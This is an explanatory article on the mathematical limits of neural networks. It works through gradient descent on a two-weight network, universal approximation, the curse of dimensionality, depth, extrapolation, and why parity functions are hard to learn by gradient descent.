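# Limits of neural networks as function approximators: why tuning a few weights differs from training billions

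## What does training do to a network's weights?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into output numbers, such as a score for each animal the photograph might show. The output for a given input depends on the network's weights (or parameters), which are stored numbers that training sets. A network in a classroom exercise may have a handful of weights, while the largest language models have trillions. People who have trained small networks, or fitted a curve with a few coefficients, form expectations about how such functions behave, and only some of these hold for large networks.

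### Units, layers and loss

A neural network is built from units, also called neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a unit as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed activation function. One popular activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts biases in the same way as the multipliers, so both count as weights.

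Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A layer's width is the number of units in it. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs has 1,001,000 weights (a million multipliers and 1,000 biases), and doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the network's total.

A loss function compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and condenses the difference into a single number, usually an average over the training data. One can picture the loss as a landscape, with a height for every possible setting of the weights. Gradient descent is the standard way down. For each weight it needs the derivative of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone grew a little. Then all the weights move at once, each against its own derivative:

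new weight = old weight − learning rate × derivative

The learning rate is a small number that people choose before training. In practice, each step uses a random batch of the training data instead of the whole set, so it takes less computation but is noisier.

### A network with two weights

Two weights are enough to show much of what makes training awkward. Take one unit that feeds a second, with no biases and no activation function:

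f(x) = w2 · w1 · x

Let the training data consist of a single point, x = 1 with desired output y = 1, and let the loss be half the squared error:

L = ½(w1·w2 − 1)²

*On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) starts from a network without activation functions. Such a network can compute only linear functions of its input, so nobody would deploy one. But its weights still multiply each other, which makes the loss a complicated function of the weights. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) recommend studying linear networks because they keep many typical behaviours of deep networks while the mathematics often stays solvable.

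The two derivatives are

∂L/∂w1 = (w1·w2 − 1) · w2

∂L/∂w2 = (w1·w2 − 1) · w1

Start at w1 = w2 = 0.5. The output is 0.25, so the error is −0.75, and each derivative is −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight moves up by 0.0375 to 0.5375. Repeating the step gives this sequence:

| Steps taken | Each weight | Output at x = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.281 |
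| 1 | 0.5375 | 0.289 | 0.253 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.331 | 0.223 |
| 10 | 0.849 | 0.720 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 0.979 | 0.958 | 0.0009 |

In the second step each derivative is −0.382, slightly larger in size than in the first, even though the error has shrunk. This is because each weight's derivative has the other weight as a factor, and both weights have grown. If w2 were zero, changing w1 would not affect the loss.

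Backpropagation computes every derivative in a network with many layers using one forward run and one backward run. The forward run computes and stores the output of each unit, here 0.5 and then 0.25. The backward run starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which is the error, −0.75. Multiplying the error by the second unit's stored input (0.5) gives the derivative for w2. Multiplying the error by w2 gives the derivative with respect to the first unit's output, −0.375, and multiplying that by x = 1 gives the derivative for w1. A deeper network repeats these multiplications layer by layer, with the slope of the activation function as an extra factor, and each layer reuses the result from the layer after it. Computing all the derivatives therefore takes only a few times as much computation as one forward run. Estimating them by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning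 the network would take a trillion runs per step for a trillion weights.

In the two-weight network's loss landscape, the gradient is zero only at the origin and wherever w1·w2 = 1. The points where w1·w2 = 1 form a curve with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The loss is zero everywhere on this curve. The settings (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−4, −0.25) all lie on it and compute the same function, f(x) = x.

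The origin is a saddle point, where the loss is ½. If both weights move away from zero together, with w1 = w2 = t, the loss becomes ½(t² − 1)², which falls at first. If they move in opposite directions, with w1 = t and w2 = −t, the loss becomes ½(t² + 1)², which rises. The Hessian, the table of second derivatives, measures these curvatures. Its diagonal entries are w2² and w1², and both off-diagonal entries are 2·w1·w2 − 1. At the origin, its eigenvalues are +1 and −1. At (1, 1), all four entries equal 1 and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so the loss curves upward across the valley and is flat along the valley floor, where a change in one weight cancels a change in the other.

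The larger eigenvalue, called the sharpness, varies along the floor. At any minimum it equals w1² + w2², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5), although both settings compute the same function. This is a small example of an objection Lejay and colleagues raise to the idea that flat minima predict well on new data. They point out that a change of weights can alter the flatness without changing any output.

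Where training ends depends on where it starts. Lejay and colleagues show that for very small steps, the quantity w1² − w2² stays constant, so the weights follow a fixed curve to the valley floor. Equal weights stay equal and arrive at (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A start at (2, 0.1) leads to about (2.06, 0.49), with w1 hardly changed. Training fails from (0.5, −0.5), or any other point with w1 = −w2, because both weights shrink towards zero and stall at the saddle. Weights that start even slightly off this line eventually escape, but it can take many steps because the gradients near the saddle are tiny. A longer chain of weights makes the saddle harder to leave. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) shows that with three or more layers, every second derivative at the origin is zero, so the curvature there doesn't indicate which direction leads down.

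### Representation, optimisation and generalisation

Petersen and Zech organise the theory of deep learning around three questions, and the two-weight network shows why it helps to keep them apart.

Training can make a network compute a function only if some setting of the weights produces the desired outputs. For example, w2·w1·x can represent any straight line through the origin but nothing else, so no training will make it compute x + 1 or x². With activation functions and enough units, a network with a single hidden layer (one between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region.

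Whether training finds the right weights can depend on where it starts. With the same network and data, gradient descent finds them from starting weights of (0.5, 0.5) but not from (0.5, −0.5).

Generalisation is a network's accuracy on data that training did not use. After training, the two-weight network returns 2 for x = 2, which is correct if the data point came from the rule y = x, but the right answer is 4 if it came from y = x². Both rules give y = 1 at x = 1, so the training loss is zero either way and cannot be used to tell which rule is right.

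According to Simon and colleagues, theorists first studied what simple models can represent, classical learning theory then addressed when learning from a limited sample generalises, and the success of deep networks has since shifted the focus to the dynamics of training.

### From two weights to trillions

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. The company published them in July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights. About 104 billion of them are active for any one token (a word or part of a word), because the network has many parallel blocks and sends each token through only a few. At two bytes per weight, the full set would occupy 5.6 terabytes.

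Developers train such models in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, typically starts from random weights and lowers a loss that measures how badly the network predicts the next token in a broad collection of text. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller language model, with 8.59 billion weights and about 10.5 trillion tokens of pretraining data. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights for a narrower purpose. After pretraining and two extensions of it, the 16-billion-weight model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) went through several rounds of fine-tuning: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, optimisation on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The data and the loss differ from stage to stage, but each stage adjusts weights by following gradients.

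"Tuning a few weights" can therefore mean either training a small network, which has only a few weights, or freezing almost all of a large trained network and adjusting a small number of values.

The two-weight example can illustrate both training a small network from scratch and adjusting a large trained model. Training w1 and w2 together from 0.5 corresponds to the small network, and the loss surface has a saddle. For the large model, suppose that training has already reached (1, 1) and the desired output then changes from 1 to 1.2. If we freeze w1 and adjust only w2, the loss is ½(w2 − 1.2)², which has one minimum and no saddle. The adjustment is easy because earlier training left w1 at a useful value. If w1 were frozen at 0.01, w2 would have to climb to 120, and if w1 were frozen at 0, no value of w2 would produce the desired output. The ease of adjusting a large trained model is therefore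 poor evidence about how hard it is to train a small network from scratch.

### What small networks lead people to expect

Training small networks from scratch suggests four general expectations:

- One can search the settings. With two weights, trying 100 values of each takes 10,000 evaluations, enough to map a good part of the landscape. With 100 weights and only 10 values for each, there are 10^100 combinations. For any network of practical size this expectation fails before training begins, and a training method has to get by on local information such as the gradient.

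- Training gets trapped. Proofs that gradient descent reaches the best setting typically require a convex, bowl-shaped loss, and Petersen and Zech point out that the loss of a neural network is generally not convex. Training might stop at a saddle point or in a spurious local minimum, a setting that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. Minimising non-convex functions is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. Lejay and colleagues add that gradient methods nevertheless routinely get past the bad points in practice; whether size itself helps is a separate matter.

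- Spare weights overfit. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can pass through every point and swing wildly in between. Classical theory generalises the worry: it bounds the gap between performance on training data and on new data by the complexity of the network relative to the number of examples, and complexity grows roughly with the number of weights. When weights outnumber examples, Petersen and Zech note, these bounds are void. That removes a guarantee of good predictions without proving that the predictions will be bad. Nor does a huge network always have more weights than data, since LLM-jp-4's pretraining supplied some 1,200 tokens per weight.

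- Each weight has a job. In the line y = ax + b, a is the slope and b the intercept, and a person can set either by hand. The two-weight network already loosens this, because only the product counts and w1 = 2 is right or wrong depending on w2. Still, someone who knows w2 can simply set w1 to 1/w2. For models with hundreds of billions of weights, Simon and colleagues consider a theory that follows individual weights "all but hopeless". Secrecy is not the obstacle, since researchers with access to a training run can record every weight and every gradient in it. The trouble, in their view, is the complexity of the interactions among weights, data and training settings.

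## Which functions can a network represent, and with how many weights?

The universal approximation theorem is the result that one hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. It doesn't specify how many weights are needed, and for functions of many inputs the number can be extremely large. The theorem alone therefore doesn't explain why neural networks work so well, although people often cite it as the reason.

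### The universal approximation theorem

A network with one hidden layer of N units computes

G(x) = a1·σ(w1·x + b1) + … + aN·σ(wN·x + bN)

Here x is the list of inputs, σ is the activation function, and each unit has its own input weights w, bias b and output weight a. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, took σ to be continuous and sigmoidal, which means that it tends to 1 for large positive totals and to 0 for large negative ones. He proved that for every continuous function f on the unit cube (all inputs between 0 and 1) and every tolerance ε > 0, some sum of this form satisfies

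|G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the cube.

*Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved a similar result for any closed, bounded region. The activation function has to rise from 0 to 1 without ever falling, but it can have jumps.

Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, showed that a piecewise continuous activation function σ that is bounded on every finite interval gives universal approximation if and only if it is not a polynomial. This covers the ReLU, which grows without limit and so is not sigmoidal. Polynomials fail because adding units cannot raise the degree of the output. If σ(t) = t², for example, the network outputs a quadratic however many units it has, and even the best quadratic approximation to x³ between −1 and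 1 is off by 0.25 somewhere.

Biases also affect which functions a network can represent. Leshno and colleagues give the example of a network with activation σ(t) = sin(t) and no biases. Its output is always 0 at x = 0, so it can't match the cosine, which is 1 there. With a bias of π/2, a single unit computes the cosine exactly.

The theorem puts no limit on the number of units or, as Cybenko points out, on the size of the weights. It also gives no method for finding the weights, and it doesn't show whether gradient descent would find them. Cybenko's proof assumes that some continuous function cannot be approximated and derives a contradiction, without constructing a network. Hornik and colleagues concluded that when a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between inputs and targets.

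Continuity is a restriction in classification, where the desired output jumps from one label to another at a border. The output of a network with a continuous activation function must pass through intermediate values there, so some points near the border will be wrong. Cybenko shows that the total volume of misclassified inputs can still be made arbitrarily small.

### Building a function out of bumps

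With one input, one can construct the approximation by hand. Three ReLU units make a triangular bump of height 1, centred at a:

bump(x) = [ReLU(x − a + h) − 2·ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − h)] / h

All three units output zero to the left of a − h. Only the first is active between a − h and a, where the bump rises to 1. The second unit then turns the slope downwards, and the third cancels this slope from a + h onwards, so the output stays at zero.

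We can approximate f by adding bumps centred at 0, h, 2h and so on up to 1, each multiplied by the value of f at its centre. At most two neighbouring bumps are active at any x, and their sum follows the straight line between the values of f at the two nearest centres. If the slope of f stays between -1 and 1, the error is at most h/2, so a spacing of 0.02, which gives 50 straight pieces, keeps the error within 0.01. Neighbouring bumps bend at the same points and can share units, so 50 ReLU units and one output bias are enough. A continuous function with steeper stretches needs a finer spacing, but some spacing always works on a closed, bounded interval.

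Sigmoidal units do the same with steps. Multiplying a unit's input weight and bias by 1,000 makes its gradual rise almost a jump, and subtracting one such unit from another that jumps at a different point produces a block. Sharper blocks require larger weights, which is one reason not to limit the size of the weights.

The construction is harder with two inputs. A unit's output depends only on the weighted sum w·x, so it is constant along every line on which that sum is constant. The three-unit bump therefore becomes a ridge across the entire plane. Leshno and colleagues solve this with an older result, which shows that sums of functions that each vary in only one direction can approximate any continuous function. They then build each of these functions out of units, and remark that the ridges seem to be the harder half of the problem.

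Polynomials can also approximate every continuous function on a bounded region, but they are of limited use when there are many inputs, as *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) observes. Any advantage of networks therefore has to come from how many weights they need.

### The price of many inputs

Dividing an interval of length 1 into cells 0.1 wide takes 10 cells. A square with sides of length 1 takes 100 cells of the same width, and a cube takes 1,000. With 100 inputs, the number of cells is 10^100, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even a small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs.

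Smoothness lowers the price without removing the exponential growth. For classical methods such as polynomials and truncated Fourier series, E and colleagues give a typical error proportional to

m^(−α/d)

where m is the number of parameters, d the number of inputs and α the smoothness of the function, roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded. Constants aside, an error of 0.1 takes 10^d parameters at α = 1 and 10^(d/2) at α = 2. This exponential dependence on d is the curse of dimensionality. Cybenko already suspected in 1989 that the overwhelming majority of approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

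DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989) proved in *Optimal nonlinear approximation* that no method, even one cleverer than a grid, can make the worst-case error shrink faster than the rate above as parameters are added, if those parameters depend continuously on the function. Continuity means that a small change in the function changes the parameters only a little.

The same grid can be used to explain the idea behind the bound. Cut the unit cube into 10^d cells and put a pyramid in each, rising with slope 1 from zero at the cell's faces to 0.05 at its centre. Multiply each pyramid by a number between −1 and 1, with at least one multiplier equal to 1 or −1, and call the resulting function g. Then −g is the same function with every pyramid flipped. Suppose a recipe assigns weights to all these functions continuously, but uses fewer than 10^d weights. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology, some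 g and its −g must receive exactly the same weights. (The simplest case of the theorem is temperature along the equator, where at any moment some pair of opposite points has equal temperatures.) One network must therefore approximate both g and −g. At the centre of a pyramid whose multiplier is 1 or −1, these differ by 0.1, so the network is wrong by at least 0.05 on one of them.

Continuity is a sensible requirement for a numerical method, but nothing about a network enforces it. Dmitry Yarotsky showed in 2018 that very deep ReLU networks can do better if the weights may jump as the function changes. For functions of bounded slope in d dimensions, his construction improves the worst-case error with m weights from about m^(−1/d) to about m^(−2/d). It stores information about many neighbouring cells in the digits of a single weight, and successive layers extract the digits. In 100 dimensions,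 an error of 0.1 then takes something like 10^50 weights instead of 10^100, which is still far too many to be practical.

Petersen and Zech prove a more extreme version. They define an activation function whose graph contains every polynomial with rational coefficients, each on its own interval. A single unit with this activation can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval, because its bias only has to select the interval that contains a close enough polynomial. Nobody would use such a unit, but it shows that the number of weights means little unless we also know how precisely each weight is stored.

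Counting bits closes this loophole. If every pyramid points either up or down, there are 2^(10^d) different functions, and any two of them differ by 0.1 somewhere, so no network can be within 0.04 of both. A network that can approximate each of them to within 0.04 therefore needs at least 2^(10^d) distinct settings of its weights, which takes at least 10^d bits, however they are divided among the weights. At two bytes per weight, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 would hold about 4.5 × 10^13 bits. By this count, a network of that size cannot approximate all the pyramid functions of 14 inputs to within 0.04, because that requires 10^14 bits.

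So no network can approximate every function of bounded slope well in high dimensions. The functions people want to learn must have some special property, and there are two well-developed proposals for what it might be.

### Barron's theorem

Andrew Barron's theorem of 1993 restricts the functions. One can write a suitable function as a superposition of waves, each with a direction, a frequency and an amplitude. Multiply every wave's amplitude by its frequency and add up the results to get a number Δ, which is large for functions with a lot of fine detail. In the form that E and colleagues give, some network with one hidden layer of n units achieves

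average squared error ≤ constant × Δ² / n

The exponent does not depend on the number of inputs, so doubling n halves the bound on the squared error whether there are 3 inputs or 3,000.

A function with finite Δ can be written as an average over an infinite population of units. If n units are drawn at random from that population and averaged, the expected squared error is the population's variance divided by n. The dimension of the space the units come from doesn't affect this rate, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. At least one choice of n units must have an error no larger than the expected error.

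Suppose a function of 100 inputs is a sum of waves whose amplitudes add up to 1 and whose frequencies are at most 100, where a wave's frequency is the sum of its absolute rates along the axes. Then Δ is at most 100. With a million units, Δ²/n is at most 0.01, whereas a grid would need 10^100 cells.

However, E and colleagues warn that Δ can itself depend on the number of inputs, and that a function needs more and more derivatives to keep Δ finite as that number grows. The bound also limits only the error averaged over the inputs, so the error can still be large in rare places. The bound is consistent with the counting argument, because most of the pyramid functions have so much independent detail in so many cells that their Δ is enormous. Barron's theorem is useful for a function already known to have a small Δ, but it doesn't establish whether recognising a face is such a function.

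### What depth adds

Depth helps with functions that repeat or nest. The standard example is the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 on the left half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the right half. Two ReLU units compute it for inputs between 0 and 1:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

A second copy of T can take the first copy's output as its input. As x moves from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy's output forms a complete tent. It forms another as x moves from ½ to 1 and T(x) falls back to 0. The composition has two teeth and four straight pieces, and each further copy doubles both numbers.

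Twenty copies use 40 units and produce 2^20 = 1,048,576 pieces. A network with one hidden layer needs 1,048,575 units to represent the same function, because with a single input each ReLU unit adds at most one bend to the graph. The deep network has 121 weights, while the shallow one has more than three million.

Matus Telgarsky proved that a network with 1,000 units in one layer can't even roughly match a function with about a million rises and falls. The network's graph has at most 1,001 straight pieces, so each piece has to approximate about a thousand rises and falls on average. The average error stays close to 0.25, the same as for a constant output of ½.

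A sawtooth with half a million teeth is an odd thing to want, but sawtooths are useful as components. On the unit interval,

x² ≈ x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − T(T(T(x)))/64 − …

and each further term cuts the largest error by a factor of four. After ten terms the error is about 2.4 × 10^−7. A deep network does this with some 30 units, while one hidden layer needs more than 700. Squares give products, because xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²], and products give polynomials. Deep ReLU networks can therefore compute a wide range of smooth functions to high accuracy with few units.

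Nesting also offers a way around the curse of dimensionality. Consider a function of four inputs with the form

g(x1, x2, x3, x4) = f3(f1(x1, x2), f2(x3, x4))

A grid for g with ten cells per axis has 10,000 cells. Separate grids for the three parts have 100 cells each, or 300 in all. A function of 100 inputs built as a tree of two-input parts has 99 parts and needs 9,900 cells. The grids have to be somewhat finer than this because errors in the early parts pass through the later ones, but the number of cells no longer grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

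Tomaso Poggio and colleagues proved a theorem based on this observation for deep networks whose connections follow the tree. For parts of bounded slope, the number of weights needed for an error ε grows roughly as (1/ε)² for each part, compared with (1/ε)^d in the general guarantee for one hidden layer. *An Introduction to Stochastic Deep Learning* presents a related theorem for ReLU networks, whose rate depends on s, the largest number of variables any part takes.

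Only evidence from real examples can show how many functions of practical interest have this modular structure. *Precision Machine Learning* takes its examples from symbolic equations, which combine operations on at most two numbers at a time. Neural networks fitted such functions better than simplex interpolation, a method that joins the data points with flat pieces. The paper hypothesizes that the networks learn to exploit the modular structure. The theorems show only that a modular solution exists among the possible weight settings.

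### Outside the region

Every guarantee so far applies only to a bounded region of inputs and doesn't limit the network's output outside it. For example, suppose a network approximates some function well between 0 and 1. Adding a unit that contributes 1,000·ReLU(x − 1) to the output changes nothing in that range, but it raises the output at x = 2 by 1,000.

Far enough from the data, the graph of a ReLU network with one input is a straight line, because it has only finitely many bends. Suppose a network joins the values of x² at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with straight lines. Its error between 0 and 1 is at most 0.016. The last piece has slope 1.75, so if no bends follow, the output at x = 10 is 16.75 instead of 100. Using 1,000 pieces makes the fit between 0 and 1 nearly perfect but raises the output at 10 only to about 19.

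In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021), Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU networks on several nonlinear functions, including a quadratic, and tested them on inputs beyond the training range. The networks fitted the functions inside the range, but soon beyond it their outputs became nearly linear along every direction from the origin. The networks extrapolated well when the target was linear and the training data covered enough directions. How well a network extrapolates therefore depends on whether the function matches the shape the network tends to produce outside the training range, and low error inside the range is little evidence that it does.

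### Inputs of any length

The approximation theorems also assume a fixed number of inputs. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, takes sequences of different lengths but processes them all with the same number of layers. A longer sequence can require more steps of computation than those layers provide.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies problems that no transformer of fixed depth can solve at every input length, under standard conjectures of complexity theory and with numbers of limited precision. One is state tracking, such as following a long list of swaps among five objects and giving the final order. Another is deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph.

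Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that both problems become solvable if the depth grows with the logarithm of the length. The swaps can be combined in neighbouring pairs, so a list of 1,024 swaps becomes 512 combined rearrangements, then 256, and after ten rounds a single one remains. A million swaps take only 20 rounds. Because each additional round doubles the length a transformer can handle, one of fixed depth can still handle quite long inputs. In their experiments, transformers trained on state-tracking tasks needed a depth close to the theoretical requirement.

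## Which functions can a network represent but not learn by gradient descent?

Even when some choice of weights would let a network compute a function exactly, training may never find those weights. One reason is that fitting a network to data is a hard search problem in general. Another, specific to gradient descent, is that for some families of functions, the gradient is nearly the same no matter which one the network is supposed to learn.

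### Training three units is NP-complete

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with n binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold and outputs one of two values. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any setting of the weights gets every example in a given labelled list right.

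Their proof turns a puzzle called set splitting into a training set. The puzzle gives some items and a list of sets of these items, and asks how to divide the items into two groups so that neither group contains a whole set from the list. If the items are 1, 2 and 3 and the sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, one solution puts 2 in one group and 1 and 3 in the other. Each training example has one binary input per item. For this puzzle, the negative examples are 100, 010 and 001, one for each item, and the positive examples are 000 and the two listed sets, written as 110 and 011.

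Each hidden unit defines a plane that cuts some of the negative examples off from 000, and the items corresponding to those examples form a group. A plane that cut off both 100 and 010 would also cut off their sum, 110, which is a positive example. Two planes that separate the positive examples from the negative ones therefore give a solution to the puzzle, and any solution gives two such planes. Six extra examples prevent the output unit from combining the planes in any other way.

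This is a worst-case result. Some training sets are hard, but real data such as photographs and sentences may not resemble them. The theorem also concerns only perfect fits by a fixed network, and Blum and Rivest point out that a different network or a different encoding of the inputs might make the same data easy to fit. In their example, the output unit is on when exactly one of the two hidden units is on. Training this network is also NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But a single threshold unit can classify the same data if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. With 100 original inputs, this unit has about 5,000 inputs, so it has more weights than the original network but is easier to train.

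### Parity

Parity is hard for gradient descent even when the training examples are random. Choose a secret subset of the input bits. The desired output is 1 if the number of ones in the subset is even and −1 if it is odd. If s is the number of ones in the subset, the network

1 − 2·ReLU(s) + 4·ReLU(s − 1) − 4·ReLU(s − 2) + …

outputs 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on as s goes up from 0. It needs one hidden unit per chosen bit. For 15 chosen bits out of 30, that makes 481 weights.

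The data also contain enough information to identify the right subset. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong subsets, so after 40 examples the chance that any of the billion or so wrong subsets still fits the data is about 1 in 1,000. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, then finds the right subset quickly.

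In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on random parities, using one hidden layer with ten ReLU units per input bit. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the number of bits grew. At around 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time. Spurious local minima do not seem to be the cause.

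They explain the failure by asking how much the gradient would change if the secret subset were a different one. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the target and g(x) the derivative of the output with respect to one weight. If the loss is half the squared error, its derivative for that weight is

average of p(x)·g(x) − average of h(x)·g(x)

over all inputs. The target appears only in the second term, which measures the correlation between h and g.

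Two different parities have zero correlation. Their product is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, and flipping any such bit changes its sign, so it averages to zero. Parities therefore behave like perpendicular axes of length 1, and the correlation of g with each parity is a coordinate along one axis. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these coordinates add up to at most the average of g(x)². If there are N possible targets, the mean squared correlation is at most that average divided by N. Adding up over all the weights gives

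variance of the gradient over targets ≤ G² / N

where G² is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output.

For 30 bits, N is 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. The part of the gradient that depends on the target is then typically at most G/32,768. A random batch of 1,000 examples gives a sampling error of roughly G/32, about a thousand times larger. Reducing the error to the size of the target-dependent part would take about a billion examples per step, as many as there are possible inputs. For 100 bits, the target-dependent part is typically below G/10^15, and ordinary rounding errors would obscure it.

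The bound applies to one setting of the weights at a time. Proofs that cover a whole training run need an assumption about errors in the gradient. Kim and Suzuki (2024) note in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that an earlier theorem of this kind holds only for certain errors chosen by an adversary. The difficulty also depends on the subset being unknown, because people who know it can set the weights themselves.

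Functions of continuous inputs can also be representable by a network but hard to learn by gradient descent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a theorem by Shamir about waves that vary along one unknown direction. It shows that, for smoothly distributed inputs, the variance of the gradient shrinks exponentially as the frequency and the number of inputs grow. Barron's theorem guarantees that a network of moderate size can approximate such a wave.

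### Why extra width doesn't remove the obstacle

N is the number of possible targets, so it doesn't depend on the network. A wider network may have a larger G, but the sampling error grows with it.

A wider network can avoid the problem only if it has enough units to cover the candidates. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) constructs such a network for parities of k bits out of D. The construction prepares k hidden units for every subset of k − 1 bits, and a single gradient of moderate precision then identifies the target. This takes 1,305 units for 3 bits out of 30. For 15 bits out of 30 it takes more than two billion, although 15 units can represent the function.

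### Hidden progress on small subsets

If the subset is known to be small, there are far fewer candidates, such as only 19,600 subsets of three bits among 50. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs in each main setting reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the number of inputs, with a larger power for larger subsets, and it grew even faster on bigger problems.

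In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then suddenly rose to 100%. Barak and colleagues found evidence that the network was not simply finding the solution by chance through random search. A random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but none of their million repeated runs did. A random search should also speed up in proportion to the number of units searching in parallel, but when they varied the width from one unit to three million, the training time levelled off.

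The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew while the loss was flat, and this growth was clearly different from random drift. The loss began to fall only once the weights on the relevant bits had become larger than all the others.

A single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1 shows where this growth comes from. Write the bits as +1 and −1, so that a parity is the product of the chosen bits. The unit is active when the sum of its inputs is positive, and the first gradient for a weight depends on the average of

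parity × that weight's input × (1 if the unit is active, otherwise 0).

An input in the subset cancels one factor of the parity and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, while any other input adds a factor and makes a product of k + 1 bits. Shorter products correlate more strongly with the sign of the sum. For a parity of two bits out of 49, the size of the derivative is 0.057 for each of the two relevant weights and 0.0012 for each of the others, so a few thousand examples are enough to distinguish the relevant weights from the rest. For a parity of four bits, the derivative for the relevant weights is 47 times smaller, at 0.0012, so detecting it takes roughly 2,200 times as many examples.

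Gradient descent can add up this weak but consistent push over many steps. Barak and colleagues' proof for standard ReLU networks requires special starting weights and very large batches, but in their experiments training often worked with ordinary random weights and even with one example per step.

### Supervising the intermediate steps

A parity of many bits is much easier to learn if the training data include intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki split a parity of 32 bits out of 64 into 31 steps, each of which multiplies two earlier values. The right pair at each step is one of at most 4,371, whereas the right subset for the whole parity is one of about 1.8 × 10^18.

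In one experiment, a one-layer transformer was trained on 100,000 examples. When the loss compared only the final answer with the correct one, the network learned nothing and its outputs stayed near zero. It solved the problem when the loss covered every step and each step received the correct results of the earlier ones during training. Without those correct results, it learned some of the steps, but early errors spoiled the later steps and the final answer never improved.

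Their theorem shows that the successful method can learn any parity to high accuracy in one large gradient step, if the number of examples grows slightly faster than the square of the number of bits. This works because the correct result of a step in the calculation, multiplied by its two correct inputs, always equals 1. For a wrong pair of inputs, the same product averages to nearly zero over the examples, so the gradient singles out the right pair.

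The network in the theorem has a fixed component that multiplies two bits, so training only has to find which bits to multiply. Someone who already knows the subset must also supply the intermediate results. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can learn a decomposition from data that include its steps, which is easier than discovering one.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a similar contrast for small transformers. Models trained to write out a chain of intermediate results computed parities perfectly at every length from 8 to 256. Models trained only on the final answer were 66% accurate at length 8 and 50% accurate, the same as guessing, at greater lengths.

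The finished network doesn't have to write out the steps. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, start training with all the intermediate results and then remove them level by level, so that each layer takes over one level of the calculation. For 32 relevant bits, this takes five stages and five layers. They prove that a simplified transformer trained this way needs only a polynomial number of examples and then gives the answer in a single forward pass. Training on final answers alone would have to find the same function without the intermediate results. However, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, found on related step-by-step tasks that transformers became less accurate on inputs from a different distribution as they absorbed more of the steps.

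### Networks built to emulate another learner

Despite the results on parity, some networks trained by gradient steps can learn large parities efficiently. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that if any algorithm can learn a class of functions in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, then some network of polynomial size can learn the class about as well through stochastic gradient descent. This includes parities, since Gaussian elimination learns them.

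Abbe and Sandon choose a network's starting weights so that it contains a complete learning algorithm before training starts. Some of the weights serve as memory, and each gradient step changes them exactly as the algorithm requires. The construction doesn't depend on which function the network has to learn. Ordinary training starts from random weights, which contain no such algorithm.

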